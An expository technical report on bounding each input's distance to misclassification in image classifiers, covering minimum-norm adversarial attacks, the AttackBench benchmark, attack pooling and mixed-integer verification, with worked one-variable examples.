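# Upper and lower bounds on each input's distance to failure, and what they imply for Wasserstein failure bounds

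## What distance to failure is and why it is bounded from two sides

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Modern image classifiers are mostly neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the one with the highest score. Such a network can label nearly all of its test images correctly and still go wrong when a correctly labelled image is changed too slightly for the eye to notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to adversarial examples in 2013, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, attribute the intense research that followed to the examples' striking resemblance to the original images.

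An input's distance to failure is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong on that input. For a linear classifier, a one-line formula gives this distance. For a deep network, researchers can rarely compute it exactly, so they compute upper and lower bounds instead. An attack searches for adversarial examples, and the distance to any example it finds is an upper bound. A verification method gives a lower bound, which is a radius within which provably no failure exists.

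### What counts as a failure

Suppose someone alters an input x into x′. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions in the literature of when the classifier fails on x′. Under "prediction change", it fails if its label for x′ differs from its label for x. Under "corrupted instance", it fails if its label for x′ differs from the true label of x. Under "error region", it fails if its label for x′ differs from the true label of x′.

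The error-region definition is closest to what people mean by a mistake, and Diochnos and colleagues argue for it. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that true labels for the altered points are usually unavailable. The rest of this report therefore uses the corrupted-instance definition. For an input with true label y, the failure region is the set of all inputs to which the classifier gives a label other than y, with y held fixed.

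Defining failure by prediction change or by a fixed true label gives the same distance when the classifier labels x correctly. If it mislabels x, then x is already in the failure region under the fixed-label definition, so its distance to failure is zero. Its distance to a different prediction is still positive, and that prediction may even be the correct one. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines robustness by prediction change and averages it over a whole test set. GoogLeNet, one of the classifiers it tests, has an error rate of 31.3% on ImageNet photographs, so nearly a third of the terms in that average would be zero under the fixed-label definition.

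Holding the label fixed has a drawback too. If someone gradually redraws a handwritten 3 as an 8, a perfect classifier will eventually switch its answer to 8, and the fixed label counts this as a failure. Fixed-label distances therefore measure the distance to a real error only when the change is too small to alter the correct label. Diochnos and colleagues show how much the definitions can differ when changes do alter it. Their inputs are random strings of bits, the true rule and the learned rule each check whether a particular set of bits are all 1, and distance is the number of flipped bits. The average distance to a changed prediction is about half the number of bits in the learned rule. The average distance to a real error is at most one more than the number of bits in the smaller rule, provided the two rules differ. For a learned rule of 40 bits and a true rule of 4, that makes about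 20 flips against at most 5. The fixed-label distance also grows with the learned rule, so in this setting it makes the classifier look safer than it is. This is much less of a problem for small changes to photographs, which seldom alter what the photograph shows.

### Measuring the size of a change

A norm assigns a size to the change x′ − x. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate (each pixel, for an image). The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, however many others change as well. A change of 0.12 in one pixel and 0.16 in another has l2 size 0.2 and l-infinity size 0.16. Once the norm is settled, the distance to failure of an input x with true label y under a classifier f is

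$$d(x,y)=\inf\{\,\|x'-x\| : f(x')\neq y\,\}.$$

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) call this quantity the "distance to misclassification" in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*. They count a tie between two labels as a mistake, so the distance is zero exactly when the classifier is wrong.

Distances in different norms are not directly comparable. For an input with n coordinates, the l2 size of a change is between its l-infinity size and √n times that size. For MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, √n is 28. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked a very small MNIST network under both norms. The changes they found averaged 0.081 in l-infinity and 1.20 in l2, which is about 15 times as large.

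### The linear case

Take a classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, that computes w·x + b and returns the sign. The margin of an input with true label y is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. A change δ alters the margin by y(w·δ). Hölder's inequality caps the size of that alteration at ‖w‖<sub>*</sub>‖δ‖, where ‖w‖<sub>*</sub> is the dual norm of the weights. The dual of l2 is l2 again, and the dual of l-infinity is l1, the sum of absolute values. Bringing the margin down to zero therefore takes a change of size at least m/‖w‖<sub>*</sub>, and a change of exactly that size does exist. So, for nonzero weights,

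$$d(x,y)=\frac{\max(0,m)}{\|w\|_*}.$$

With w = (3, 4) and a margin of 1, the l2 norm of the weights is 5, so the distance to failure in l2 is 1/5, or 0.2. The l1 norm of the weights is 7, so the distance in l-infinity is 1/7, or about 0.143. For an input with label +1, subtracting (0.12, 0.16), which has l2 norm 0.2, lowers the score by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and subtracting 1/7 from both coordinates lowers it by 3/7 + 4/7 = 1.

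This derivation gives both a lower and an upper bound on the distance to failure. Hölder's inequality applies to every possible change, so no change smaller than 0.2 can cause a failure. The change (0.12, 0.16) shows that 0.2 is enough. For a linear classifier the two bounds are equal, so the distance is known exactly.

The calculation extends easily to more than two labels. For each wrong label, divide the margin (the true label's score minus the wrong label's score) by the dual norm of the difference in weights. The smallest of these ratios is the distance to failure. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive this for the l2 norm, and a lemma in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018), on the distance from a point to a union of half-spaces, covers any norm. The runner-up label may not be the nearest one. If the runner-up trails by 1 with weight difference (3,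 4) and another wrong label trails by 1.5 with weight difference (6, 8), their l2 distances are 0.2 and 0.15.

In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) fitted multinomial logistic regression, a linear classifier for multiple classes, to real image collections and computed each image's exact distance to the decision boundary. The median distance was 0.40 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.10 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. They could not compute exact distances for the deep networks in the same study.

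### Why a deep network has no such formula

A deep network alternates linear maps with nonlinear steps, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. As long as no ReLU switches between these two states, the network behaves as one linear map and the margin formula holds. But changing the input can flip some of the ReLUs, and each new pattern of states brings new effective weights. Forty ReLUs allow up to 2<sup>40</sup> patterns, roughly a trillion, and practical networks have far more than forty. The nearest failure may lie in a region of the input space where the effective weights are largely unrelated to those at x.

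Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the same obstacle geometrically. A linear classifier gives one label on a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, so the distance to failure is the distance to the closest face. The corresponding region of a network is not a polyhedron. Their DeepFool attack approximates it with one at every step and moves to the closest face of that polyhedron, but they note that this procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. Exact methods exist, but the problem is NP-complete, and as of *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) they could find the minimum only for very small networks.

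### One example against every point in a ball

A single misclassified input x̃ is enough to give an upper bound on the distance to failure of x. Running the classifier once on x̃ confirms that the label is wrong, and the distance to failure then cannot exceed ‖x̃ − x‖, which is the attack upper bound. This bound holds however the attacker found x̃, so the attack itself does not need to be trusted.

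A lower bound of r needs much more, because it claims that no point in the ball of radius r around x is a failure, and a single counterexample refutes that claim. There are too many points to test one by one. If each pixel of an MNIST image may move by at most one brightness level in either direction, up to 3<sup>784</sup> images are within reach, a number with 375 digits. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) explains that an attack has to settle a "there exists" statement, while robustness is a "for all" statement. A verifier therefore has to reason about the whole ball at once, which Hölder's inequality makes possible in the linear case. If the verifier proves that the ball contains no failure, r is a verified lower bound.

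Both bounds stay valid even when the method that computes them is poor. A weak attack finds a failure farther away than necessary, so its upper bound is too high but still true. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), which uses adversarial examples as upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary, describes one way this happens. Far from the boundary, the network's output can be almost flat, so its gradient nearly vanishes. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in a direction computed from the gradient, then measures the distance much less accurately. Its upper bound can be far too high even on ordinary test images. On a small convolutional MNIST network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the single-step method needed changes about as large as the images themselves, measured in l2 norm, to make 90% of the images fail.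 The changes found by the DeepFool attack averaged a fifth of that size.

Weak verification underestimates the distance to failure. Zero is always a valid lower bound, and some methods do little better. One old technique multiplies the maximum amounts by which each layer can amplify a change. On an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, Weng and colleagues report that this technique proves an average l-infinity radius of 0.00007. Their own method, Fast-Lin, proves 0.022 on the same network, and their attacks find adversarial examples at 0.148. All three bounds are valid, but 0.00007 is too far below the other two to be useful.

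If a poor attack finds no failure within radius r, one may still exist there, and if a poor verifier fails to prove safety at radius r, the input may still be safe. But Marro and Lombardi point out that a heuristic attack never reports a vulnerability that is absent, and a lower-bound method never certifies a vulnerable input.

### The bracket and the gap ratio

The bracket for an input is the interval from its verified lower bound to the upper bound found by an attack. The gap ratio is the upper bound divided by the lower bound. It equals 1 when the distance is known exactly and grows without limit as the lower bound approaches zero. A verifier typically checks one radius at a time, so researchers find the largest provable radius by binary search. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) does this with its relaxations and compares the results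 with upper bounds from an attack.

The very small MNIST network of Weng and colleagues, with 20 neurons per layer, is a rare case where the true distance is known as well as the bounds. In l-infinity, the best lower bound averages 0.0319 and the attack upper bound averages 0.0806, a gap ratio of about 2.5. Reluplex, an exact solver, gives a true average of 0.0777. The upper bound is therefore about 4% too high, while the lower bound is only about 41% of the true distance, so nearly all of the gap comes from the lower bound. These are averages over 100 images, each with one randomly chosen wrong label as the target. The distance to failure allows any wrong label, so it can be smaller than these targeted distances but not larger.

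Two numbers bracket the distance to failure only if they concern the same input, norm and classifier, and the lower one is proven. Some popular measures fail one of these conditions. The CLEVER score estimates a lower bound by sampling how steeply the network's output changes near the input. Its average on the same small network is 0.0428, well below the exact value, but it is not guaranteed to be below the exact value for every input. Randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over noisy copies of the input, gives a radius that holds with high probability but applies to the averaged classifier, not the original one. Nanda and colleagues compared such radii with attack distances on the original networks and cautioned against relying heavily on the comparison.

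### From single inputs to distributions

Inputs in deployment rarely follow quite the same distribution as the inputs in a test set. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two such distributions lie. One can picture a distribution P as probability mass piled up on the possible inputs, and a second distribution Q as the same mass piled up differently. Moving an amount p of mass over a distance s costs p·s, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to rearrange P into Q:

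$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\Pi}\big[\|x-x'\|\big],$$

where Π runs over all plans that start from P and end at Q. Because the total mass is 1, this cost is the average distance that the mass travels. Ho-Nguyen and Wright keep the true label fixed during the move by giving any change of label an infinite cost, which matches the failure region defined above.

In a test set of 100 images, each image carries a mass of 0.01. Moving ten images by 0.2 each and leaving the rest in place gives an average distance of 10 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.02, and so does moving a single image by 2. A limit on the average distance therefore differs from a limit on how far each input may move. The Wasserstein ball around P contains all distributions that can be reached from P by moving its mass an average distance of at most δ, where δ is the ball's budget.

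Moving mass p from an input into its failure region uses p times that input's distance to failure from the budget, and mass on inputs the classifier already gets wrong uses none. Moving mass from the inputs with the smallest distances first therefore moves the most mass within the budget, so the distances and the mass on each input are all one needs to know about the classifier.

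## How minimum-norm attacks find upper bounds

Any adversarial example gives a valid upper bound on an input's distance to failure, so attacks differ only in how small a change they find and how much computation they need. Most strong attacks follow a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the network's scores fastest. Computing each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Researchers call these passes queries and count them to compare how much computation attacks need.

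### Minimising the norm or fixing the radius

A minimum-norm attack works directly on the definition of distance to failure. It tries to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq y,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n,$$

where the last condition keeps every pixel within its valid range. A fixed-radius attack takes a radius ε instead and searches the ball around x for the point with the highest loss L, a number that rises as the true label's score falls behind the others:

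$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ L(x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, explain why the fixed-radius problem is easier than the minimum-norm problem. Its constraint limits the size of δ, so an attack can take a gradient step and then project the result back into the ball. The recent fixed-radius attack in *SDM* (2026) does this in l2 by scaling the gradient to length 1, taking a step of length α, and shrinking the total change to length ε if it is longer. In the minimum-norm problem, the constraint is on the network's label, and there is no simple projection onto the failure region.

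A fixed-radius attack can still produce a small upper bound when run repeatedly at different radii. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares attacks, halves the radius after each success and doubles it after each failure. Once it has one radius that worked and one that did not, it bisects between them. It allows ten runs in all.

For example, suppose a classifier takes a single number x, gives it the score f(x) = 2 − x², and is right exactly when the score is positive. At x = 1 the score is 1, and the nearest failure is at √2, a distance of √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Suppose also that a fixed-radius attack finds a failure whenever the ball contains one. Starting from radius 1, the attack finds a failure at 1 and 0.5 but not at 0.25. Seven bisections between 0.25 and 0.5 then reduce the smallest radius at which it finds a failure to 0.416.

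On a real network the attack may miss a failure. The bisection then searches only larger radii, so an early miss can leave the final bound far too high. The ten runs also share one query budget. Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 queries per image, or about 200 per radius. Even so, APGD, a fixed-radius attack that adjusts its own step size, was among the best attacks in their benchmark when they ran it this way.

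### DeepFool: linearise and project

DeepFool, the 2015 attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear around the current point and jumps to where the linear version would change its label. With two labels and a score f whose sign gives the label, the step from the current point x<sub>k</sub> is

$$r_k=-\frac{f(x_k)}{\|\nabla f(x_k)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_k),\qquad x_{k+1}=x_k+r_k.$$

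The length of this step is |f(x<sub>k</sub>)| divided by the norm of the gradient. This is the formula for the exact distance to a linear classifier's boundary, with the gradient in place of the weights. If the new point still has the old label, DeepFool linearises again there and takes another step. With more than two labels, at each step it computes this length for every wrong label and moves towards the label with the shortest length. In l-infinity, it divides by the l1 norm of the gradient and moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the gradient's sign. Because the steps often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final change by 1.02 to push the input across.

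For f(x) = 2 − x² at x = 1, the score is 1 and the derivative is −2, so the step is 1/2. This single step reaches a failure at 1.5, where the score is −0.25. Without the extra 2%, the upper bound is therefore 0.5. This is about 21% too large because the score falls faster and faster on the way to the boundary, while the straight-line approximation has a constant slope.

Bisecting the segment from 1 to 1.5 removes the excess. The classifier is right at 1.25 and 1.375 but wrong at 1.4375, which lowers the bound to 0.4375. Further halvings bring the bound as close as we like to 0.414, the true distance in this one-coordinate example. For an image with hundreds of pixels, bisection only finds a boundary crossing on the line DeepFool took, and the nearest failure may lie in another direction.

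On the convolutional MNIST network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image on a laptop. An earlier method by Szegedy and colleagues took more than four seconds, and its changes were about 25% larger on average.

### Carlini-Wagner: a penalty and a search over its weight

The older method replaced the constraint on the label with a penalty, and Carlini and Wagner refined this idea in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Write m(x′) for the margin at x′, the true label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The l2 version of their attack, in the form that accepts any wrong label, minimises

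$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\big(m(x'),0\big).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive while the classifier is right and zero once it is wrong, and the weight c sets the balance between them. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found that the one built on raw scores worked best. They keep each pixel in range by writing it as x′<sub>i</sub> = ½(tanh w<sub>i</sub> + 1) and optimising over w, which can take any value. Clipping the pixels inside the objective instead would make the gradient zero wherever a pixel had gone past its limit, and the search could get stuck there.

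On the one-number classifier, the attack minimises δ² + c·max(2 − (1 + δ)², 0). With c = 0.2, the minimum is at δ = 0.25, where the classifier is still right, so the attack has not found a failure. As c rises, the minimum moves outwards, following δ = c/(1 − c), until it reaches the boundary at δ ≈ 0.414 when c ≈ 0.293. It stays there for every larger c.

On an MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent rarely produced an adversarial example with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always did but the changes were larger. They therefore use a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance at the best c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

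This search makes the attack slow. Rony and colleagues plotted the best weights for MNIST images, which ranged from 2<sup>−11</sup> to 2<sup>5</sup>, a factor of about 65,000, so no single value suits all images. The attack library in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) stops the search when c exceeds a preset ceiling, so an image that needs a larger weight gets no upper bound. Carlini and Wagner also targeted one wrong label at a time, so finding the nearest failure of any kind required a separate run for every wrong label. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they sampled 100 labels instead. Several later attacks, including the primal-dual method PDPGD, adjust the weight during a single run.

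### DDN and FMN: a radius that shrinks and grows

DDN (decoupled direction and norm), the attack of Rony and colleagues, has no penalty weight. It keeps the change at a set length ε<sub>k</sub> and adjusts that length after checking the label. In each iteration it adds a step of length α along the loss gradient, rescales the total change, and clips the pixels to their valid range:

$$\delta_k=\delta_{k-1}+\alpha\frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_2},\qquad x_k=x+\varepsilon_k\frac{\delta_k}{\|\delta_k\|_2},$$

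$$\varepsilon_k=\begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1}&\text{if }x_{k-1}\text{ is misclassified},\\(1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attack uses the gradient only to set the direction of the change, and uses success or failure only to set its length. It returns the smallest successful change it found.

With γ = 0.1 and a starting length of 1 on the one-number classifier, the length first grows to 1.1, because x = 1 itself is classified correctly, and then shrinks by a tenth at a time to 0.426. The next value, 0.384, is too short to cross the boundary. The length then rises to 0.422, falls to 0.380 and rises to 0.418, crossing the boundary each time. One shrink followed by one growth multiplies the length by 1 − γ², here 0.99, so the successful values approach the boundary in steps of 1%. The best upper bound so far is 0.418, and the true distance is 0.414.

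Dropping the weight search makes DDN much faster than the Carlini-Wagner attack. Rony and colleagues used DDN to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs in under ten minutes, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours and gave worse untargeted results.

Pintor and colleagues extended the idea beyond l2 in 2021 with FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack. Until FMN has found a failure, it sets the radius with the linear distance formula, adding the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient to the current length. Afterwards it uses

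$$\varepsilon_k=\begin{cases}\min\{(1-\gamma_k)\,\varepsilon_{k-1},\ \|\delta^{*}\|\}&\text{if }x_{k-1}\text{ is misclassified},\\(1+\gamma_k)\,\varepsilon_{k-1}&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where δ* is the smallest successful change so far. The factor γ<sub>k</sub> decreases during the run, so the radius swings less and less around the boundary. FMN projects onto the ball rather than its surface, and swapping in the projection for another norm adapts the attack to l1 or l-infinity.

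### FAB and Brendel-Bethge: staying close to the original

DeepFool measures each step from the current point. After several steps it may have reached the boundary by a detour, and nothing in its update pulls it back towards x. FAB (fast adaptive boundary), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, adds such a pull. It linearises the classifier at x<sub>k</sub> and projects two points onto the resulting flat boundary, the current point and the original input. If d<sub>k</sub> and d<sub>k</sub><sup>orig</sup> are the two displacements, the next point is

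$$x_{k+1}=(1-\alpha_k)\,(x_k+\eta d_k)+\alpha_k\,(x+\eta d_k^{\text{orig}}),$$

where η is slightly above 1, to push the point across, and α<sub>k</sub> sets the strength of the bias towards x. If the new point is a failure, FAB records its distance and then moves it a tenth of the way back towards x before linearising again.

The one-number example has only one direction, so the two projections coincide and the bias has no effect, but the backward move still helps. With η = 1, FAB's first step lands at 1.5, as DeepFool's does. FAB then moves back to 1.45 and linearises there, which gives a boundary estimate of 1.4147. This point is also a failure, so the second step lowers the upper bound from 0.5 to 0.4147.

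The Brendel-Bethge attack, which Brendel, Rauber and colleagues presented in 2019, approaches from the other side. It starts from an input in the failure region, which may be far from x, and bisects towards x until it reaches the boundary. From there it walks along the boundary, with each step solving a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|x-(x_k+\delta)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(x_k)+\nabla m(x_k)\cdot\delta=0,\quad\|\delta\|_2\le r,$$

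again with pixels in their valid range. The equation keeps the step on the linearised boundary, and the limit r keeps it short enough for the linearisation to hold. Among the steps that satisfy both conditions, the attack takes the one that ends closest to x. It cannot begin without a failure to start from.

### Sigma-zero and APGD<sub>min</sub>

Some attackers want to change as few coordinates as possible, by any amount. Researchers call the number of changed coordinates the l0 norm, although it is not strictly a norm. Gradient descent cannot minimise it directly, because a count stays constant under small changes and so has a zero gradient almost everywhere. Sigma-zero, an attack from 2024 by Cinà, Villani and colleagues, replaces the count with a smooth approximation and minimises, up to a constant,

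$$\max\big(m(x+\delta),0\big)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}.$$

With σ = 0.001, a coordinate that changes by 0.1 adds 0.91 to the sum, close to the 1 it would add to an exact count, and one that changes by 0.01 adds 0.09. After each step, the attack resets all changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the example remains adversarial and lowers it otherwise.

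*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes APGD<sub>min</sub>, a newer attack that turns APGD into a minimum-norm method without repeated runs at different radii. It takes its first radius from the linear distance formula. Like FMN, it then shrinks the radius towards the size of the best change so far after a success and expands it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and restarts from its best adversarial example. In the same paper, an algorithm divided 12,000 queries among seven attacks for the best joint result. It gave APGD<sub>min</sub> 9,000 queries in l1, 7,500 in l-infinity and 2,900 in l2, where the older attacks are stronger.

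### How AttackBench ranks attacks

Papers that introduce a new attack usually show it beating earlier ones, but they use different models, settings and budgets. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks on equal terms. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks against five CIFAR-10 models, some trained to resist attack, and ran the better implementations against four ImageNet models as well. They used all CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 from ImageNet. AttackBench wraps each model in code that counts queries, stops the attack after 2,000, and records the smallest adversarial change found, because some implementations return their final change even when they found a smaller one earlier.

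For each image, the smallest distance found by any of the attacks serves as the reference. AttackBench then plots attacked accuracy against the radius, once for the attack in question and once for the reference distances. Let A<sub>a</sub> and A<sub>*</sub> be the areas under these two curves, ρ the clean accuracy (the share of unperturbed images classified correctly), and ε<sub>0</sub> the radius at which the reference curve reaches zero. The optimality of attack a is

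$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}.$$

It equals 1 if the attack matches the reference on every image and 0 if it never succeeds within ε<sub>0</sub>. The area under an attacked-accuracy curve is ρ times the average distance over the correctly classified images, provided that any distance above ε<sub>0</sub> counts as ε<sub>0</sub>. Writing ū<sub>a</sub> and ū<sub>*</sub> for these averages simplifies the measure to

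$$\xi_a=\frac{\varepsilon_0-\bar u_a}{\varepsilon_0-\bar u_*}.$$

A high score does not mean that an attack's distances are within a few percent of the reference. If the reference distances average 0.5 and the largest, ε<sub>0</sub>, is 2, an attack that averages 0.6 scores 1.4/1.5, or 93%, although its distances are 20% too large on average. If one unusually robust image raises ε<sub>0</sub> to 5, the same attack scores 98%.

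Optimality compares an attack's distances with the smallest distances any attack found, so it doesn't measure how close they are to the true distances. Cinà and colleagues call this reference an "empirical lower bound", but it is the smallest of many upper bounds, and the true distance can be smaller still. If every attack in the benchmark returned exactly twice the true distance on every image, all of them would score 100%.

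Each score is an average over the models for that dataset. In l0, sigma-zero leads with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. In l2, DDN ranks first on both datasets, tied with APGD on CIFAR-10 at 92.9%. In l1, PDPGD leads on CIFAR-10 with 93.2%, and APGD leads on ImageNet with 98%. In l-infinity, a version of APGD that tries several wrong labels in turn leads with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale or project the gradient so that its size does not determine the step length, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size.

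The lower end of the ranking needs more careful reading. The version of the Brendel-Bethge attack in Foolbox, one of the libraries tested, scores only 30.9% in l2 on CIFAR-10. It made no backward passes against the undefended model, so it apparently never found a starting point. It did run against another model in l-infinity, where it scored 90.7%. Some entries also don't match the scoring formula. One library's version of APGD made a single forward pass per image against the undefended model, which can only identify images the model already misclassifies. Its score under the formula should be 0, but its published l2 score is 66.2%.

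### Why the distances come out too large

An attack that follows the gradient can reach a failure that is not the nearest one. Let the score be f(x) = (x + 1)(3 − x)e<sup>−x</sup>, which is positive between −1 and 3, and suppose a tie, f(x) = 0, counts as a mistake. The nearest failure to x = 0 is at −1, a distance of 1. But the score at 0 is 3 and the derivative is −1, so DeepFool moves right by 3, lands on the far boundary and returns a distance of 3. Bisection can't reduce this distance, since there is no failure between 0 and 3. If DeepFool starts from −0.5 instead, it steps left to −1.9, and bisection towards 0 then gives the true distance. Many attacks therefore repeat the search from several random starting points.

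Gradients can also be uninformative. On the classifier f(x) = 2 − x², the derivative at x = 0.1 is only −0.2, so DeepFool takes a step of 9.95 when the nearest failure is 1.31 away. At x = 0 the derivative is zero and DeepFool cannot take a step. Researchers call a network's gradients masked or obfuscated when they are useless for finding failures that exist. Some defences cause this by including steps that have no derivative, and others by adding randomness that makes gradient estimates misleading. Rony and colleagues recount that attackers broke such defences by using the real network in the forward pass and an approximate gradient in the backward pass.

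AttackBench includes a CIFAR-10 model with a defence of this kind. Foolbox's DeepFool found an adversarial example for every image on this model, but its l2 optimality was 0.9%. By the simplified formula, its average capped distance was within 1% of the largest distance the best attacks needed for any image. Two versions of FAB scored 1.2% and 1.4%, while the best version of APGD scored 95.8%. DeepFool and FAB both divide by the size of the gradient to decide how far to move, which probably explains their low scores. Anyone using only these two attacks would have thought the model far more robust than it is.

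Stopping an attack too early has a similar effect. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) tested MNIST networks with weights and activations restricted to two values. Training on adversarial examples appeared to make such a network considerably more robust when the Carlini-Wagner attack ran for 10 to 100 iterations. At 1,000 iterations, any remaining benefit was within random error.

Settings that look minor can matter just as much. For l1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9% in AttackBench, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts, which was one in the original and five in the Toolbox. The extra starts used up the queries at each radius, so the search ended before it had tried smaller radii. For l2 attacks on ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2% and another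 library's version 95.9%. These two versions used different losses, and the better one used a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all scores are multiplied by the same factor.

### Pooling attacks

Because every attack upper bound is valid, so is the smallest of several:

$$u_{\text{pool}}(x)=\min_{a}\,u_a(x).$$

The gain comes from taking the smallest distance that any attack finds for each image. Suppose one attack finds distances of 0.5 and 0.9 on two images and another finds 0.8 and 0.4. The attacks average 0.7 and 0.6, but the smaller distances for each image average 0.45. No attack in AttackBench matched the reference distances on average across the models, so even the best one missed some smaller distances that other attacks found.

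Scionis and colleagues build pools of attack runs for this purpose. They run each attack without a target, then add runs from random starting points and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong labels. Any misclassification counts, even if a run aimed at one label ends at another. They choose the combination of runs whose results come closest to the full pool's within 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries, and test it on 13 models not used to choose it.

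AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that tests one radius at a time. These pools improved on it most in l2. On one ImageNet model, accuracy at radius 3 was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query pool. AutoAttack used only about 2,200 queries per image, but the pool had already reached 16.8% with 4,000. At the standard l-infinity radii, AutoAttack remained ahead by 0.2 percentage points on average.

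More queries can only lower the distances a pool finds, and Scionis and colleagues use this to compare models with fewer queries. If a new model's attacked accuracy after 4,000 queries is below an older model's after 12,000 at every radius, they reject the new model without further attacks. This is sensible if 12,000 queries is the agreed test, but it does not prove that the older model is more robust, because its true distances may also be much smaller than the ones the pool found. A proof would need a lower bound on the older model's distances.

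A pool also offers little protection when all its attacks share a weakness. Scionis and colleagues use only gradient-based attacks in their pools, and they acknowledge that masked gradients can mislead all of them. They suggest adding attacks that use no gradients, like the one in AutoAttack. Pooling can work very well on small networks without deliberate gradient masking. Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven attacks with exact distances on such networks and found average overestimates of 2.04% to 4.65%.

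## How exact verification finds the distance and what it costs

A complete verifier determines, given enough time, whether a failure exists within a given radius of an input. Running it at several radii narrows the range that contains the distance to the nearest failure, whereas attacks give only upper bounds on that distance. For a ReLU network, the verifier must account for every on-or-off pattern of the ReLUs, and methods differ in how they rule out most patterns without trying each one.

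A classifier small enough to check by hand has one input x, two ReLUs and the score

$$s(x)=6-4\max(x,0)+3\max(x-1,0).$$

The model is right while its score is positive. The score is 6 for negative x, falls to 2 at x = 1, and equals 3 − x from there on. It reaches 0 at x = 3, so the distance to failure from x = 0 is 3.

### Encoding the network as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program consists of linear constraints on a set of variables, some of which must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers routinely handle such programs. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses these programs in a verifier called MIPVerify.

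Let z be the value that enters a ReLU and h = max(z, 0) the value that leaves it, and suppose that z stays between l and u for every input in the ball. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero, and if l ≥ 0, it always equals z. Tjeng and colleagues call such a neuron stable, and one linear equation describes it. An unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a binary variable a:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

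When a = 0, the third constraint forces h to be zero. When a = 1, the fourth becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. In each case the other upper limit has no effect, because z always lies between l and u.

In the rest of the encoding, a pair of linear constraints on each pixel defines the l-infinity ball, and a failure means that some wrong label scores at least as high as the true one. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the pixel values form an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, the ball's radius is a verified lower bound on the input's distance to failure.

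In the two-ReLU classifier at radius 0.5, the value entering the second ReLU lies between −1.5 and −0.5, so that neuron is stable and only the first one needs a binary variable. At radius 2.5, both neurons are unstable.

### Why tight bounds decide the running time

A solver starts by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. But the constraints then allow outputs the network cannot produce. At radius 2.5, the bounds on the first ReLU are −2.5 and 2.5. At x = 1 its true output is 1, but with a = 0.7 the constraints allow 1.75. The score could then be −1, which looks like a failure even though the real score at that point is 2. With looser bounds of −10 and 10, the constraints would allow an output of 5.5 and a score of −16.

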